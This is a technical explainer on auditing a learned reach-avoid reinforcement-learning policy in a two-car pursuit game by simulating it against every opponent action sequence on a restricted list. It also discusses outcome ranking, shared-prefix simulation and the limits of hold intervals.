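# Testing a learned reinforcement-learning policy against every opponent action sequence on a restricted list

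## The game, the learned policy and the value it predicts

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a program scores the result, and training adjusts the controller towards behaviour that scores better. The result is often a neural network that does well in ordinary test runs but that nobody can understand by inspecting it, so engineers look for ways to find its failures before using it to control a real machine. If the controller faces an adversary, a tester can freeze the trained controller, write a restricted list of action sequences the adversary could take, simulate each one and look at the worst outcome. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) did this in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, using a pursuit game between two simulated cars.

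Both players are Dubins cars, a standard simplified vehicle that drives forward at constant speed and can only steer. Each car has three actions: turn left at a fixed rate, turn right at the same rate, or go straight. The state of the game is six numbers, two coordinates and a heading for each car. The attacker starts inside a circle of radius 1 and tries to reach a target circle of radius 0.5 at its centre. The defender tries to catch the attacker by coming within 0.25 of it. The attacker also loses if it leaves the outer circle. Both cars have a speed of 0.75 and a turn rate of 3 radians per unit of time, so the tightest circle either can drive has a radius of 0.25, the same as the capture range.

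A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A simulator is a program that computes the next state from the current state and both cars' actions. The audited policy is the trained controller, which is frozen during the test and here steers the attacker. The opponent is the player whose actions the test varies, here the defender. In other applications, the opponent may be a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that the tester treats as a player. The game is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker tries to minimize a single outcome score and the defender tries to maximize it.

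### Scoring a whole trajectory

The score uses two margins. The target margin *l* is the attacker's distance from the centre minus 0.5, so it is negative inside the target. The safety margin *g* is the larger of two numbers: the attacker's distance from the centre minus 1, and 0.25 minus the distance between the cars. It turns positive when the attacker leaves the outer circle or the defender catches it. The score does not penalize the defender for leaving the circle. *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (2025) still uses this sign convention for attacking and defending drones.

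To score a trajectory, take each time *t*, find the largest *g* up to then, and keep whichever is larger, that number or *l* at *t*. The reach-avoid payoff is the smallest result over all times:

$$\text{payoff} = \min_{t}\ \max\Big\{\, l_t,\ \max_{k \le t} g_k \Big\}$$

It is negative exactly when the attacker is inside the target at some moment and nothing has gone wrong by then. Two invented runs with the same *l* illustrate this.

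| Time | *l* | *g*, late capture | Score so far, late capture | *g*, early capture | Score so far, early capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.02 |

With the late capture, the payoff is −0.05, a success, because the attacker reached the target at time 2 and the defender caught it only at time 3. With the early capture, the payoff is 0.02, a failure. The attacker still enters the target afterward, but the running maximum keeps the positive *g* from time 1. An attacker that circles forever without being caught also fails, because its *l* never drops below zero.

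The plain reach-avoid task is defined to ignore everything after the agent reaches the goal. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) treats the stricter task, in which the agent must keep avoiding hazards after it arrives, as a separate problem. The best policy for the stricter task may need to remember what has already happened, while the plain task requires only the current state.

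Most reinforcement learning instead optimises a sum of rewards or costs along the way, with later ones discounted. Hsu and colleagues call such sums "proxies" for the property an engineer wants, and the arithmetic for their simplest experiment shows why. In that experiment, a point moves past obstacles towards a target. The sum-based learner minimises total cost, with a cost of −1 for a step into the target, a penalty for a step into an obstacle, and a discount of 0.95 per step. If a path clips an obstacle at step 10 and reaches the target at step 20, a penalty of 0.1 gives a total cost of 0.1 × 0.95¹⁰ − 0.95²⁰, or about −0.30. Staying safe and never arriving costs 0, so minimising cost favours the collision. With a penalty of 1, the same path costs about +0.24, and staying safe has the lower cost.

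The experiment went much the same way. Training on the sum gave a decent set of successful starting states only with the larger penalty, and even then the paths often ran close to obstacles. In a second layout, with two thin obstacles, the policies trained on sums failed to steer around them from the central region, while the policy trained on the reach-avoid payoff was right almost everywhere. Another penalty might have worked there, but someone would have had to find it, and the reach-avoid payoff has no penalty to tune.

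### Working backwards from the end

Learning needs a recursive form of the payoff. Write V(s) for the payoff that best play achieves from state s, and s′ for the next state. With a single car choosing action *a*,

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{ g(s),\ \min\big\{ l(s),\ \min_{a} V(s') \big\} \Big\}$$

This calculation runs backwards along the early-capture column. The value is −0.10 at time 3 and max{−0.08, min{−0.05, −0.10}} = −0.08 at time 2. At time 1 the safety margin of 0.02 is larger than the favourable value from time 2, so the value becomes 0.02 and stays there back to the start.

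Repeating this update from an arbitrary first guess need not settle on the right answer. Hsu and colleagues repair it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the game continues for another step:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\max\{l(s), g(s)\} + \gamma \max\Big\{ g(s),\ \min\big\{ l(s),\ \min_{a} V(s') \big\} \Big\}$$

This is the discounted reach-avoid Bellman update. It is a contraction, which means that applying it to two different guesses at V shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its original size. Applying it repeatedly therefore makes every guess converge to the same function.

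Discounting makes the predicted value pessimistic. Take a state with *l* = 0.30 and *g* = −0.20 whose next state has value −0.05. Without discounting, the state is also worth −0.05. With γ = 0.8, it is worth 0.2 × 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.05 = +0.02, so a winning state is counted as lost. The exact discounted solution errs only in this direction, and the error vanishes as γ approaches 1. Training is extremely slow if γ starts near 1, so training for the two-car game started with γ = 0.8 and halved the gap between γ and 1 after each twentieth of the run, up to a cap of γ = 0.999999.

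For two players, replace the minimum over *a* by a minimum over the attacker's action *a* and a maximum over the defender's action *d*:

$$\min_{a} V(s') \quad\longrightarrow\quad \min_{a}\max_{d} V(s')$$

The attacker chooses its action first, and the defender responds after seeing that choice. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022) use the same order in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* because they consider it conservative. Their signs are reversed, so positive means success and the controller maximises. They also place the discount differently, and their exact solution recovers the correct winning set at any γ below 1.

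In the simulator, the cars move at the same time. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), which introduced minimax Q-learning, Littman points out that simultaneous moves may require randomised play, as in rock, paper, scissors, whereas some deterministic policy is always optimal when players take turns. Letting the defender reply second avoids the need to randomise, but gives it slightly more information than a real defender would have.

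### A table of nine numbers

Q-learning stores a value for each action in each state. Littman's minimax version stores one for each pair of actions. With three actions per car that makes a 3-by-3 table, and each entry forecasts the payoff if both cars take those actions now and play well afterwards. Here is an invented table for one state:

| Attacker | Defender left | Defender straight | Defender right | Worst for attacker |
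|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Straight | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Right | 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.05 |

The attacker's policy picks the row whose largest entry is smallest, so it drives straight. The defender's policy then picks the largest entry in that row, which is also straight. That entry, −0.03, is the predicted value of the state. If the defender had to choose first, the highest value it could guarantee would be −0.08, so choosing second gains it 0.05 in this state.

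A grid with 50 cells along each of six dimensions would need 15.6 billion such tables. A neural network instead computes each table when it is needed, taking six numbers as input and returning nine. Hsu and colleagues used three hidden layers of 512 units and four million training updates for the two-car game. Before the main training, they fitted the network to max{*l*, *g*}, the score if the game stopped immediately.

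Their algorithm, the double deep Q-network, keeps two copies of the network, an online network and a target network. The simulator plays games, with many random actions early in training and few later, and stores each step in a memory. For a stored step, the online network chooses the pair of actions at the next state, and the target network supplies the value of that pair. The Bellman update turns this value into a training target. The online network then shifts its forecast for the stored pair towards the training target, and the target network's weights move a hundredth of the way towards the online network's.

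The method uses two networks because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives an example in which three actions are equally good and the errors are uniform between −1 and 1. The largest estimate then exceeds the true value by 0.5 on average. Having another network evaluate the chosen action reduces this bias, but the target network is a lagging copy with much the same errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the reduction as partial. In the two-car table the bias runs in both directions, since the attacker's minimum tends to be too low and the defender's maximum too high.

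### Why the proof stops at the table

Hsu and colleagues prove that one-player tabular Q-learning with the discounted update converges with probability 1 on a finite grid, provided that training keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. (Their printed formula takes a maximum over the next action where the update takes a minimum, apparently a misprint.) *A Multi-Step Minimax Q-learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) gives similar convergence conditions for standard two-player minimax Q-learning.

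The theorem relies on each update shrinking the error. Correcting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, but a network uses the same weights for all states, so correcting its prediction at one state shifts its predictions at others. The fitting can therefore add more error than the update removed. Lagoudakis and Parr (2013), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, state that the argument would still hold if the fitting step never pushed two value functions further apart, measured in the same way as the contraction. Neural networks do not guarantee this. For minimax Q-learning with a generic approximator, the paper describes the guarantees as "essentially none".

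*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a two-state example in which the predicted values diverge. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The approximator has a single weight θ and predicts θ for state 1 and 2θ for state 2. The discount is 0.99, and 99% of the training data come from state 1. When θ is positive, the target at state 1 is 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ, which is above the prediction of θ, so the update raises θ, which raises the target again. Updates at state 2 lower θ, but they are too small and too rare to offset this. On average, each update increases θ by about 0.97θ times the learning rate, so any starting error grows without limit.

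The reach-avoid update prevents that runaway because its training target always lies between *g*(s) and the larger of *l*(s) and *g*(s), whatever the network predicts for the next state. Bounded targets can still be wrong, and here an error that moves the value across zero is enough to turn a loss into a predicted win. Theory offers little help in locating such errors. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, write that Q-learning with function approximation is still not fully understood and may be unstable even when the approximator is linear.

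### Predicted value and rollout value

Without a guarantee, one can still check the value the network predicts from a state against a simulation. The rollout value is the payoff from starting the simulator in that state and letting both learned policies play. Hsu and colleagues note that the rollout value is as accurate as the simulator and that it describes the actual policy. If training went badly, the rollout shows a bad result, which is correct for that policy.

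A false success is a state where the forecast is success but the test run fails, and a false failure is a state where the forecast is failure but the test run succeeds. Success here means the attacker's success. Both terms depend on which forecast and which test are being compared, because a rollout can be the test of the network's prediction or a forecast that some harsher test contradicts.

The network often predicts success from a state where the rollout then fails. Hsu and colleagues report rates of these false successes of 6.6% and 7.9% for a single Dubins car with no opponent, depending on how sharply the car can turn, and 20% for a simulated lunar lander. The rate for the two-car game was higher than any of these. Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 starting states that their network classed as winning in a game with three carts and a disturbance. In the version trained without extra pessimism,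 85.4% of the runs succeeded.

For the lone car, false forecasts of success are easy to eliminate by using the rollout as the forecast instead of the network's predicted value. The simulator is deterministic, so the forecast is the run itself and the false-success rate is exactly zero. When the game includes a defender, this holds only against the learned defender. Its moves come from the same table as the attacker's, so if the network wrongly rates a strong defensive move as weak, the learned defender will not play it, and the rollout will never reach the states where the attacker would have lost.

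## Listing the opponent's sequences and ranking the outcomes

Hsu and colleagues tested how the attacker copes with other defenders by replacing the learned defender in the simulator with fixed lists of steering actions. The attacker still steers by its network and can respond to the defender at every time step, while the defender follows its list to the end whatever the attacker does. The simulator then goes back to the start and runs the next list.

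The procedure for one start state is short:

1. Freeze the audited policy, so that it always picks the same action in the same state.
2. Pick a start state.
3. Choose the actions the opponent may use, the horizon (how many time steps a run lasts) and the hold interval (how many time steps the opponent must keep an action before it may change).
4. Write down every opponent sequence that these choices allow.
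5. Simulate the audited policy against each sequence from the start state.
6. Rank the resulting trajectories from worst to best for the audited policy.
7. Record the worst trajectory and its payoff. This payoff is the exhaustive value of the start state.

The test produces a trajectory that anyone can replay and a value to compare with the rollout value. If the rollout value is negative and the exhaustive value is positive, the rollout forecast was a false success, because the attacker beat the learned defender but lost to a fixed action sequence. The learned defender therefore missed a chance to win. The attacker may also have steered badly, or it may have started from a state that no attacker could win.

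Engineers have used tests of this kind to verify control software. *Simulator Semantics for System Level Formal Verification* (Mancini, Mari and colleagues, 2015) describes campaigns that simulate a deterministic system against every admissible sequence of disturbances, up to a fixed horizon and with a fixed time step between disturbances. The result is PASS, or FAIL with a sequence that broke the system. Assumptions about the hardware keep the list finite and relevant. In the paper's engine example, only two of the four sensors can fail, faults come at least a second apart, and each fault clears within a second. The hold interval also shortens the list for the two-car game, but it has less physical justification, because a real defender could turn the wheel sooner.

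### How fast the list grows

Hsu and colleagues gave each run 50 time steps. With three actions and a free choice at every step, the defender has 3⁵⁰ possible sequences, about 7 × 10²³. They divided the 50 steps into ten intervals of five steps and had the defender keep one action throughout each interval, which leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Here is how the count depends on the hold interval (the last column uses a shortcut that the next part explains):

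| Hold interval | Choices per run | Sequences | Steps if simulated separately | Steps if sharing beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 9 | 450 | 300 |
| 10 | 5 | 243 | 12,150 | 3,630 |
| 5 | 10 | 59,049 | 2,952,450 | 442,860 |
| 2 | 25 | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| 1 | 50 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

For a single start state on a computer that simulates a million steps per second, the last column comes to less than half a second with a hold interval of five, about 29 days with a hold interval of two, and 34 billion years with no hold.

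In general, *b* actions and *m* intervals give *b*ᵐ sequences. Halving the hold interval doubles *m* and so squares the length of the list. Adding a second defender with its own three actions also squares it, since the pair then has nine joint actions. Giving the single defender a fourth action would lengthen the list less, by a factor of about 18. The method therefore suits opponents with few actions and runs with few decisions, and the tester has to choose which actions to include and when the decisions occur.

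### Simulating each shared beginning once

Many of the 59,049 sequences start the same way. For example, three sequences turn left for the first nine intervals and differ only in the last five steps, when they turn left, go straight or turn right. Simulating each one separately repeats the first 45 steps, which give identical results every time because both the simulator and the frozen attacker are deterministic.

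The remedy is to arrange the sequences as a tree. The start state is the root, and each branch is one interval of five steps with one defender action. The first layer has 3 branches, the second 9, the third 27, and so on up to 59,049 in the tenth:

$$5 \times (3 + 9 + 27 + \dots + 3^{10}) = 5 \times 88{,}572 = 442{,}860 \text{ steps}$$

That is less than a sixth of the 2,952,450 steps needed to simulate each sequence separately. For a long list, sharing steps reduces the total by a factor of close to *m*(*b* − 1)/*b*, which here is 10 × 2/3, or 6.7. The total still grows exponentially, because two thirds of the tree's branches are in its last layer.

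A program can search the tree depth first. It simulates one interval, saves the state, and continues to the next interval. When it reaches the end, it goes back to the latest saved state that still has an untried action. It never needs more than ten saved states at once. Each holds the game state, along with the largest *g* and the lowest score so far, which the program needs to calculate the payoff. If the policy has internal memory, the program must save that memory too.

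Nazaria (2019), in *Simulation Based Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, applies the same idea to existing collections of sequences that are unsorted and too large for a computer's main memory. The program sorts the sequences in dictionary order and compares each with the one before it to find their common beginning. It then writes a script telling the simulator when to store a state, reload it, inject a disturbance or continue running. Nazaria tested this on sequences of 150 intervals for a model of the Apollo lunar module. The script required about a twentieth of the original amount of simulation for 83 million sequences, and less than a hundredth for 833 million.

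The thesis reports a 581-fold saving for 4.2 billion sequences, more than sharing beginnings alone can achieve. Every distinct sequence has at least one interval that it shares with no earlier sequence, so sharing beginnings can save at most a factor of 150 when sequences are 150 intervals long. The sorting step also removes duplicates, which may explain the rest of the saving.

Sharing beginnings between sequences requires a simulator that can save and restore its state, and some cannot. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) tested a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, which they received as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. To return to an earlier moment, they had to replay the run from the beginning. Even when a simulator can save and restore its state, an error in doing so could make the test skip behaviour without anyone noticing.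 Mancini and colleagues raise this concern about simulation campaigns in general and address it by formally defining what the simulator's commands do. For two cars, it is enough to spot-check the tree by simulating a few hundred random sequences from the start and comparing the results.

Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* to look for failures of a neural network that steers a car around obstacles. They extend existing trajectories with partial simulations instead of starting each test from scratch. They give up trying every input so that they can test in a much richer environment.

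If the defender catches the attacker at the end of the third interval, that settles the outcome of all 2,187 sequences that begin with those three actions, so the program can skip 16,395 steps. A tester who only wants to know whether any listed sequence beats the attacker can stop the search at the first capture. However, the tester then won't learn how many sequences beat the attacker, and losing to one sequence in 59,049 is a different sort of problem from losing to half of them.

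### Capture, unfinished, success

To choose the worst trajectory, Hsu and colleagues sort trajectories into three classes by how well the attacker does. The attacker's worst outcome is leaving the outer circle or getting caught. The middle class is being neither caught nor at the target after 50 steps, and the best outcome is reaching the target. They do not rank trajectories within a class, but the payoff is the natural tie-breaker.

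Why not rank by payoff alone? Consider two invented runs from the same start:

| Run | *l* at each step | *g* at each step | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured | 0.40, 0.05 | −0.50, 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Unfinished | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | negative throughout | 0.10 |

In the captured run, the score is max{0.40, −0.50} = 0.40 at the start and max{0.05, 0.02} = 0.05 at the capture, and the payoff is the smaller of the two, 0.05. In the unfinished run, *g* never affects the score, so the payoff is the attacker's closest approach to the target, 0.10. The defender wants a high payoff, so by payoff alone the unfinished run is worse for the attacker, even though the attacker is still free and getting closer to the target.

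The two numbers mean different things because only the captured run is over. If both runs continued, the captured run could not score below 0.02 whatever the attacker did next, but the unfinished run could still drop below zero and become a success.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish safety properties from liveness properties in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, and a single recorded run can refute it. A liveness property requires that some good event eventually happens, and refuting it takes a formal argument. So a capture is a concrete counterexample, while an unfinished run shows only that the attacker has not arrived yet.

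Both rankings give the same result on whether any listed sequence stopped the attacker. Captured and unfinished runs have positive payoffs and successful runs have negative ones, so the exhaustive value is positive exactly when at least one listed sequence stopped the attacker (leaving aside payoffs of exactly zero). But the rankings can select different runs and therefore give different values. In the example, the exhaustive value is 0.05 although another run scored 0.10, so the exhaustive value is not an upper limit on the payoffs in the list.

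The size of the payoff also depends on when the simulator stops. If it stops the captured run at the capture, the payoff is 0.05. If it continues and the attacker enters the target, the payoff falls to 0.02, or to the value *g* has reached by then if that is larger. A tester who wants to compare payoff sizes between start states has to use the same stopping rule for every run.

### A second round for unfinished runs

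If the worst run is unfinished, no listed sequence led to a capture or a boundary crossing, but at least one kept the attacker from the target for 50 steps. Hsu and colleagues then simulate all 59,049 sequences again, starting from the state where that run ended. The two rounds cover 100 time steps, the same length as the ordinary rollouts they compared with the network's predictions.

The ranking matters more at this point. If the tester had ranked by payoff alone in the example above, the unfinished run would have ranked worst, and the second round would have started from where that run ended. The attacker might then have won against every continuation, and the test would have reported a success from a start state where the first round had already found a capture. Ranking captures first prevents this.

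The two halves also have to fit together when the tester records the payoff. Write P₁ and P₂ for the payoffs of the halves and G₁ for the largest *g* in the first half. The payoff of the joined run is

$$\min\big\{ P_1,\ \max\{ G_1, P_2 \} \big\}$$

If P₁ = 0.10, G₁ = −0.15 and P₂ = −0.20, the whole run scores −0.15, because the attacker's margin was smaller in the first half than in the second. Reporting only P₂ would overstate the attacker's margin, but the sign would be the same, because P₁ is positive and G₁ is negative in any unfinished run.

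A second round adds at most 59,049 sequences, or 442,860 steps if shared beginnings are run only once. A full search over all 20 intervals would cover 3²⁰ sequences, about 3.5 billion. It would take 26 billion steps on the same basis, 29,525 times as many as the two rounds together.

The second round continues only one first half, so the test can miss a capture. Suppose that in one unfinished run the defender chases the attacker around the rim and keeps it 0.30 from the target. In another, the attacker gets to within 0.10, but by then the defender has moved between it and the target. The payoff of an unfinished run is just the closest approach and doesn't reflect where the defender ended up, so the tie-breaker picks the first run. If the attacker can escape the defender in that run but would have run into it in the other, the test misses the capture because it never continues the second run.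 Comparing the end states by the network's predicted value would take the defender's position into account, but the test would then depend on the same estimate whose errors it is supposed to catch.

A slower fix is to restart from several unfinished runs. Restarting from 100 of them takes about 44 million steps, which is under a minute at a million steps per second. If the first round leaves only 100 unfinished runs, this completes the full 20-interval search, because runs in which the attacker has already succeeded need no continuation. The full search takes 3.5 billion steps only if every first-round run is unfinished. It would make sense to count the unfinished runs before deciding how many to follow up.

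### Ranking by total reward

A tester whose controller learned from a sum of rewards or costs may want to rank runs by that sum. In the experiment with the moving point, the cost is −1 for reaching the target and +1 for a violation, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, and the run ends at whichever comes first. The total cost is then −0.36 for a success at step 20, −0.10 for a success at step 45, 0 for an unfinished run, +0.10 for a violation at step 45, and +0.36 for a violation at step 20.

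These totals rank the three classes in the same order as before and sort the runs within each class by time, so an early capture is worse than a late one and a slow success is worse than a quick one. The order of the classes can change if the penalty is small and the simulator lets a run continue after a violation, because a collision followed by arrival can then rank above an unfinished run, as it did for the moving point.

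Ranking outcomes by total reward makes most sense for tasks with no sharp line between success and failure, such as saving fuel or time. It shows how much the worst opponent sequence on the list can reduce performance. In the attack-defense game, the attacker either gets in or does not, so the three classes are more useful than total reward.

### Ranking by likelihood

Neither ranking takes account of how probable a sequence is. Lee and colleagues argue that for many systems this makes the worst case uninformative, because a failure is nearly always possible. An oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no controller could avoid the crash. Their method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely failure. It needs a probability model of the disturbances, p(x | s), which gives the probability (or probability density) of disturbance x in state s, and it maximises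 the product of these probabilities along the run:

$$\max_{x_0, x_1, \dots}\ \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure}$$

Ranking the two-car list by likelihood instead of severity can reverse the order of two captures. Suppose a defender goes straight in any interval with probability 0.8 and turns left or right with probability 0.1 each. A sequence with one turn and nine straight intervals has probability 0.8⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.013. A sequence with four turns and six straight intervals has probability 0.8⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.000026. If both end in capture, the one-turn sequence ranks first because it is 512 times as likely, even if the defender catches the attacker much further from the target in the four-turn sequence. Adaptive stress testing does not distinguish between mild and severe failures.

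Lee and colleagues train a second learner to choose the disturbances instead of listing every sequence. The learner's reward includes the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. It also receives a bonus if the run ends in failure, or a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing, if it does not. If the bonus is too small, training can favor harmless runs. With a bonus of zero, the one-turn capture scores −4.31, while ten straight intervals that end with a miss distance of 0.3 score −2.23 − 0.3 = −2.53. In this example, a bonus of 21 guarantees that every failure scores higher than every non-failure. Someone who has the complete list can discard the runs that did not fail and sort the rest by probability, without having to choose a bonus.

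Taking likelihood into account does not exclude all unavoidable failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes that the tested vehicle could not have prevented, and to find the same types repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) similarly criticizes failure searches in general for tending to settle on one failure, either the most likely or the most severe, and leaving the others unexplored.

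A complete list has an advantage here because the tester knows the outcome of every sequence on it. Adding up the probabilities of all the failing sequences gives the exact probability that the attacker fails against this model of the defender, for this start state and hold interval. The most likely failure alone can be a poor guide to that total. In the example, 512 four-turn captures would together be as probable as the single one-turn capture, and the list contains 3,360 four-turn sequences.

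Ranking sequences by likelihood requires a believable probability model. For gusts of wind or sensor faults, records can supply one. For a defender trying to win, a low probability is little reassurance, since the defender may learn which rare sequence works and play it every time. That is a good reason to rank the two-car runs by outcome and to keep likelihood for non-adversarial disturbances.

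## What restricting the opponent leaves out

A defender that follows a fixed sequence of steering actions never observes the attacker, but observing it would not help if the audited policy and the simulator are both deterministic. The defender in the two-car test is more limited than a real one because it can change action only every five steps and can steer in only three ways.

### A full list is as strong as any reacting opponent

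A reacting opponent is a rule that picks each action based on everything that has happened so far. Li and colleagues define it formally as a non-anticipative strategy, meaning one that can't use knowledge of the future. If two runs have the same control inputs up to some moment, the opponent must act identically in both up to that moment.

Let such an opponent play against the audited policy π from a start state s₀. The policy picks π(s₀), the opponent picks some action d₀, and the simulator computes the next state. Each later step works the same way:

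$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ \pi(s_t),\ d_t\big)$$

Over 50 steps, a reacting opponent produces 50 actions, d₀ to d₄₉. Replaying those actions from s₀ as a fixed sequence gives an identical run. The first state is the same, so the policy picks the same action, which leads to the same second state, and so on to the end. A list of every per-step sequence must contain this one, so the reacting opponent can't do more damage than the worst sequence on the list.

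Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994) make the same point in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* about algorithms that must answer each request before seeing the next. Against a deterministic algorithm, an adversary that adapts to the answers is no stronger than one that writes down all its requests beforehand, because the second adversary can work out the algorithm's answers in advance.

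Testing every sequence on the list also covers a defender that sees the attacker's action before choosing its own. The defender had this advantage during training, but a frozen attacker's next action depends only on the state, so seeing it adds no information. Randomising doesn't help the defender either, because the average result can't be worse for the attacker than the result of the worst single sequence. The test also works for an attacker with internal memory if every run starts with the same memory.

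The argument applies to only one start state at a time. A sequence that wins from one start may fail from another, so the tester needs a new search for each. The policy must also break ties consistently. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, note that a state can have several equally good actions and choose one arbitrarily, which is fine here if the program makes the same choice every time. Finally, the reacting opponent must have the same actions and decision times as the list. The disturbance in Fisac and colleagues' paper acts in continuous time and may follow any measurable signal, so it can change at any instant, which no list of 50 choices can cover.

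### When the policy or the simulator is random

Suppose the attacker flips a coin to choose the left or right gate and starts towards it, and the opponent then blocks one gate. An opponent that watches the attacker blocks the correct gate every time, while a fixed action sequence blocks it half the time. If the opponent must block the correct gate at ten pairs in a row to win, the watching opponent still always wins, but a fixed sequence wins on average once in 1,024 runs. The odds are the same if the policy is deterministic and a random gust in the simulator pushes the attacker towards either gate with equal probability.

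A tester can make runs deterministic by fixing the random seed, the number that determines all the coin flips in a run, and then searching the full list for each seed. But this can instead overstate what an opponent can do. An opponent that has to choose its gate before the coin lands can block no more than half the time, yet the search will find a block for every seed because it tries both gates.

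| Opponent chooses | Best fixed sequence | Best reacting opponent | Best sequence for each seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the coin lands | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Before the coin lands | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In general, the opponent's true chance of winning lies between the values in the first and last columns. The gap between them matters for controllers that sample their actions, as many learned policies do. Testing such a controller with its most probable action in every state makes the list valid again, but the result then applies to a fixed version of the controller that never samples.

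Ben-David and colleagues discuss a case in which the gap is large. A cache holds K pages of memory, and the algorithm must choose a page to drop whenever a request needs one that is not there. An adversary can make any deterministic algorithm lack the requested page at least K times as often as it would with the best choices in hindsight. If the requests are fixed in advance, the best randomised algorithm reduces this factor to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 5.2 for K = 100. But if the adversary can watch the algorithm's answers, and the comparison is still with the best choices in hindsight, randomising doesn't help and the factor is at least 100 again.

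### Winning moves that the hold interval removes

The simulated cars are deterministic, so testing the policy against a full list of opponent action sequences would show whether any of them makes it fail in the 50-step game. Hsu and colleagues simulated 59,049 sequences, a tiny part of that list, and a small example shows what such a test can miss.

An opponent starts at 0 on a line and can move by −1, 0 or +1 at each step. It wins only if it is at +3 after three steps and at +1 after five. To do this it must move +1 three times and then −1 twice, so only one of the 243 per-step sequences wins. With a hold interval of five, the opponent repeats one action for all five steps, so the list has only three sequences, which end at +5, 0 and −5. All three lose, so the policy passes the test as safe even though one per-step sequence beats it.

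The winning sequence is simple. The opponent changes direction only once, after step three, but the list excludes any sequence with that turn.

The same restriction can make the worst result from the list look milder than the result of an ordinary rollout. The learned defender can change action at every step, so its moves may not be on the list. Hsu and colleagues report a case where the attacker beat every listed sequence but lost to the learned defender, and they attribute it to the hold interval. The tester can fix this by recording the learned defender's actions during the rollout and adding them to the list as one more sequence. If both tests use the same horizon, the worst listed outcome can then never be better for the attacker than the rollout.

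### Shorter intervals are not always harsher

It would be natural to expect a shorter hold interval to give a harsher test. Extend the example to six steps, with the same winning condition and a sixth move that doesn't matter:

| Hold interval | Sequences | Winning sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 0 |
| 1 | 729 | 3 |

With a hold interval of three, the opponent can play +, +, +, −, −, − and win. A hold interval of two gives a longer list, but that list doesn't include this win. The third and fourth moves have to be the same, so an opponent that reaches +3 has to continue to +4 and can't get back in time.

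Shortening the hold interval guarantees a worst outcome at least as bad as before only when the new interval divides the old one exactly. If the interval goes from three to one, for example, the opponent can reproduce any old sequence by repeating each action three times, so the new list contains the whole old list. The two-car test used an interval of five, and the only shorter interval that divides five is one, which would produce 7 × 10²³ sequences. A search with an interval of two would cover 14 million times as many sequences as the original and could still miss a capture that the original found. A tester who expects to refine the search would do better to start with an interval of eight and shorten it to four, then two.

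Two features of the two-car procedure complicate this guarantee. One is that a capture can have a smaller payoff than an unfinished run, so outcomes should be compared by class rather than by payoff. The other is that the second round continues only the worst unfinished run. With a finer list, the first round may select a different unfinished run, and the attacker may win from there even though the coarser search found a capture in its second round. The guarantee therefore holds for a single round, or for a search that continues every unfinished run.

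Giving the opponent more actions while keeping the old ones can't improve the policy's worst outcome. Replacing some actions with others can improve it or make it worse. A longer horizon can also improve it, because a policy playing the attacker that hasn't won after 50 steps may win by step 60.

### When extreme actions are enough

In the game Hsu and colleagues define, the defender has three actions (full left, straight and full right), and the list includes them all. A real car can steer by any amount, so the list might leave out a sequence that is worse for the policy.

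For many systems in continuous time, extreme actions suffice. The condition is that the dynamics are affine in the opponent's action, meaning that the action enters as itself times some factor, plus terms that don't involve it. In a Dubins car, the steering action *u* is simply the rate at which the heading changes. Write ∂V/∂θ for how fast the game's value V changes with the defender's heading θ. The steering action then contributes

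$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta}\, u$$

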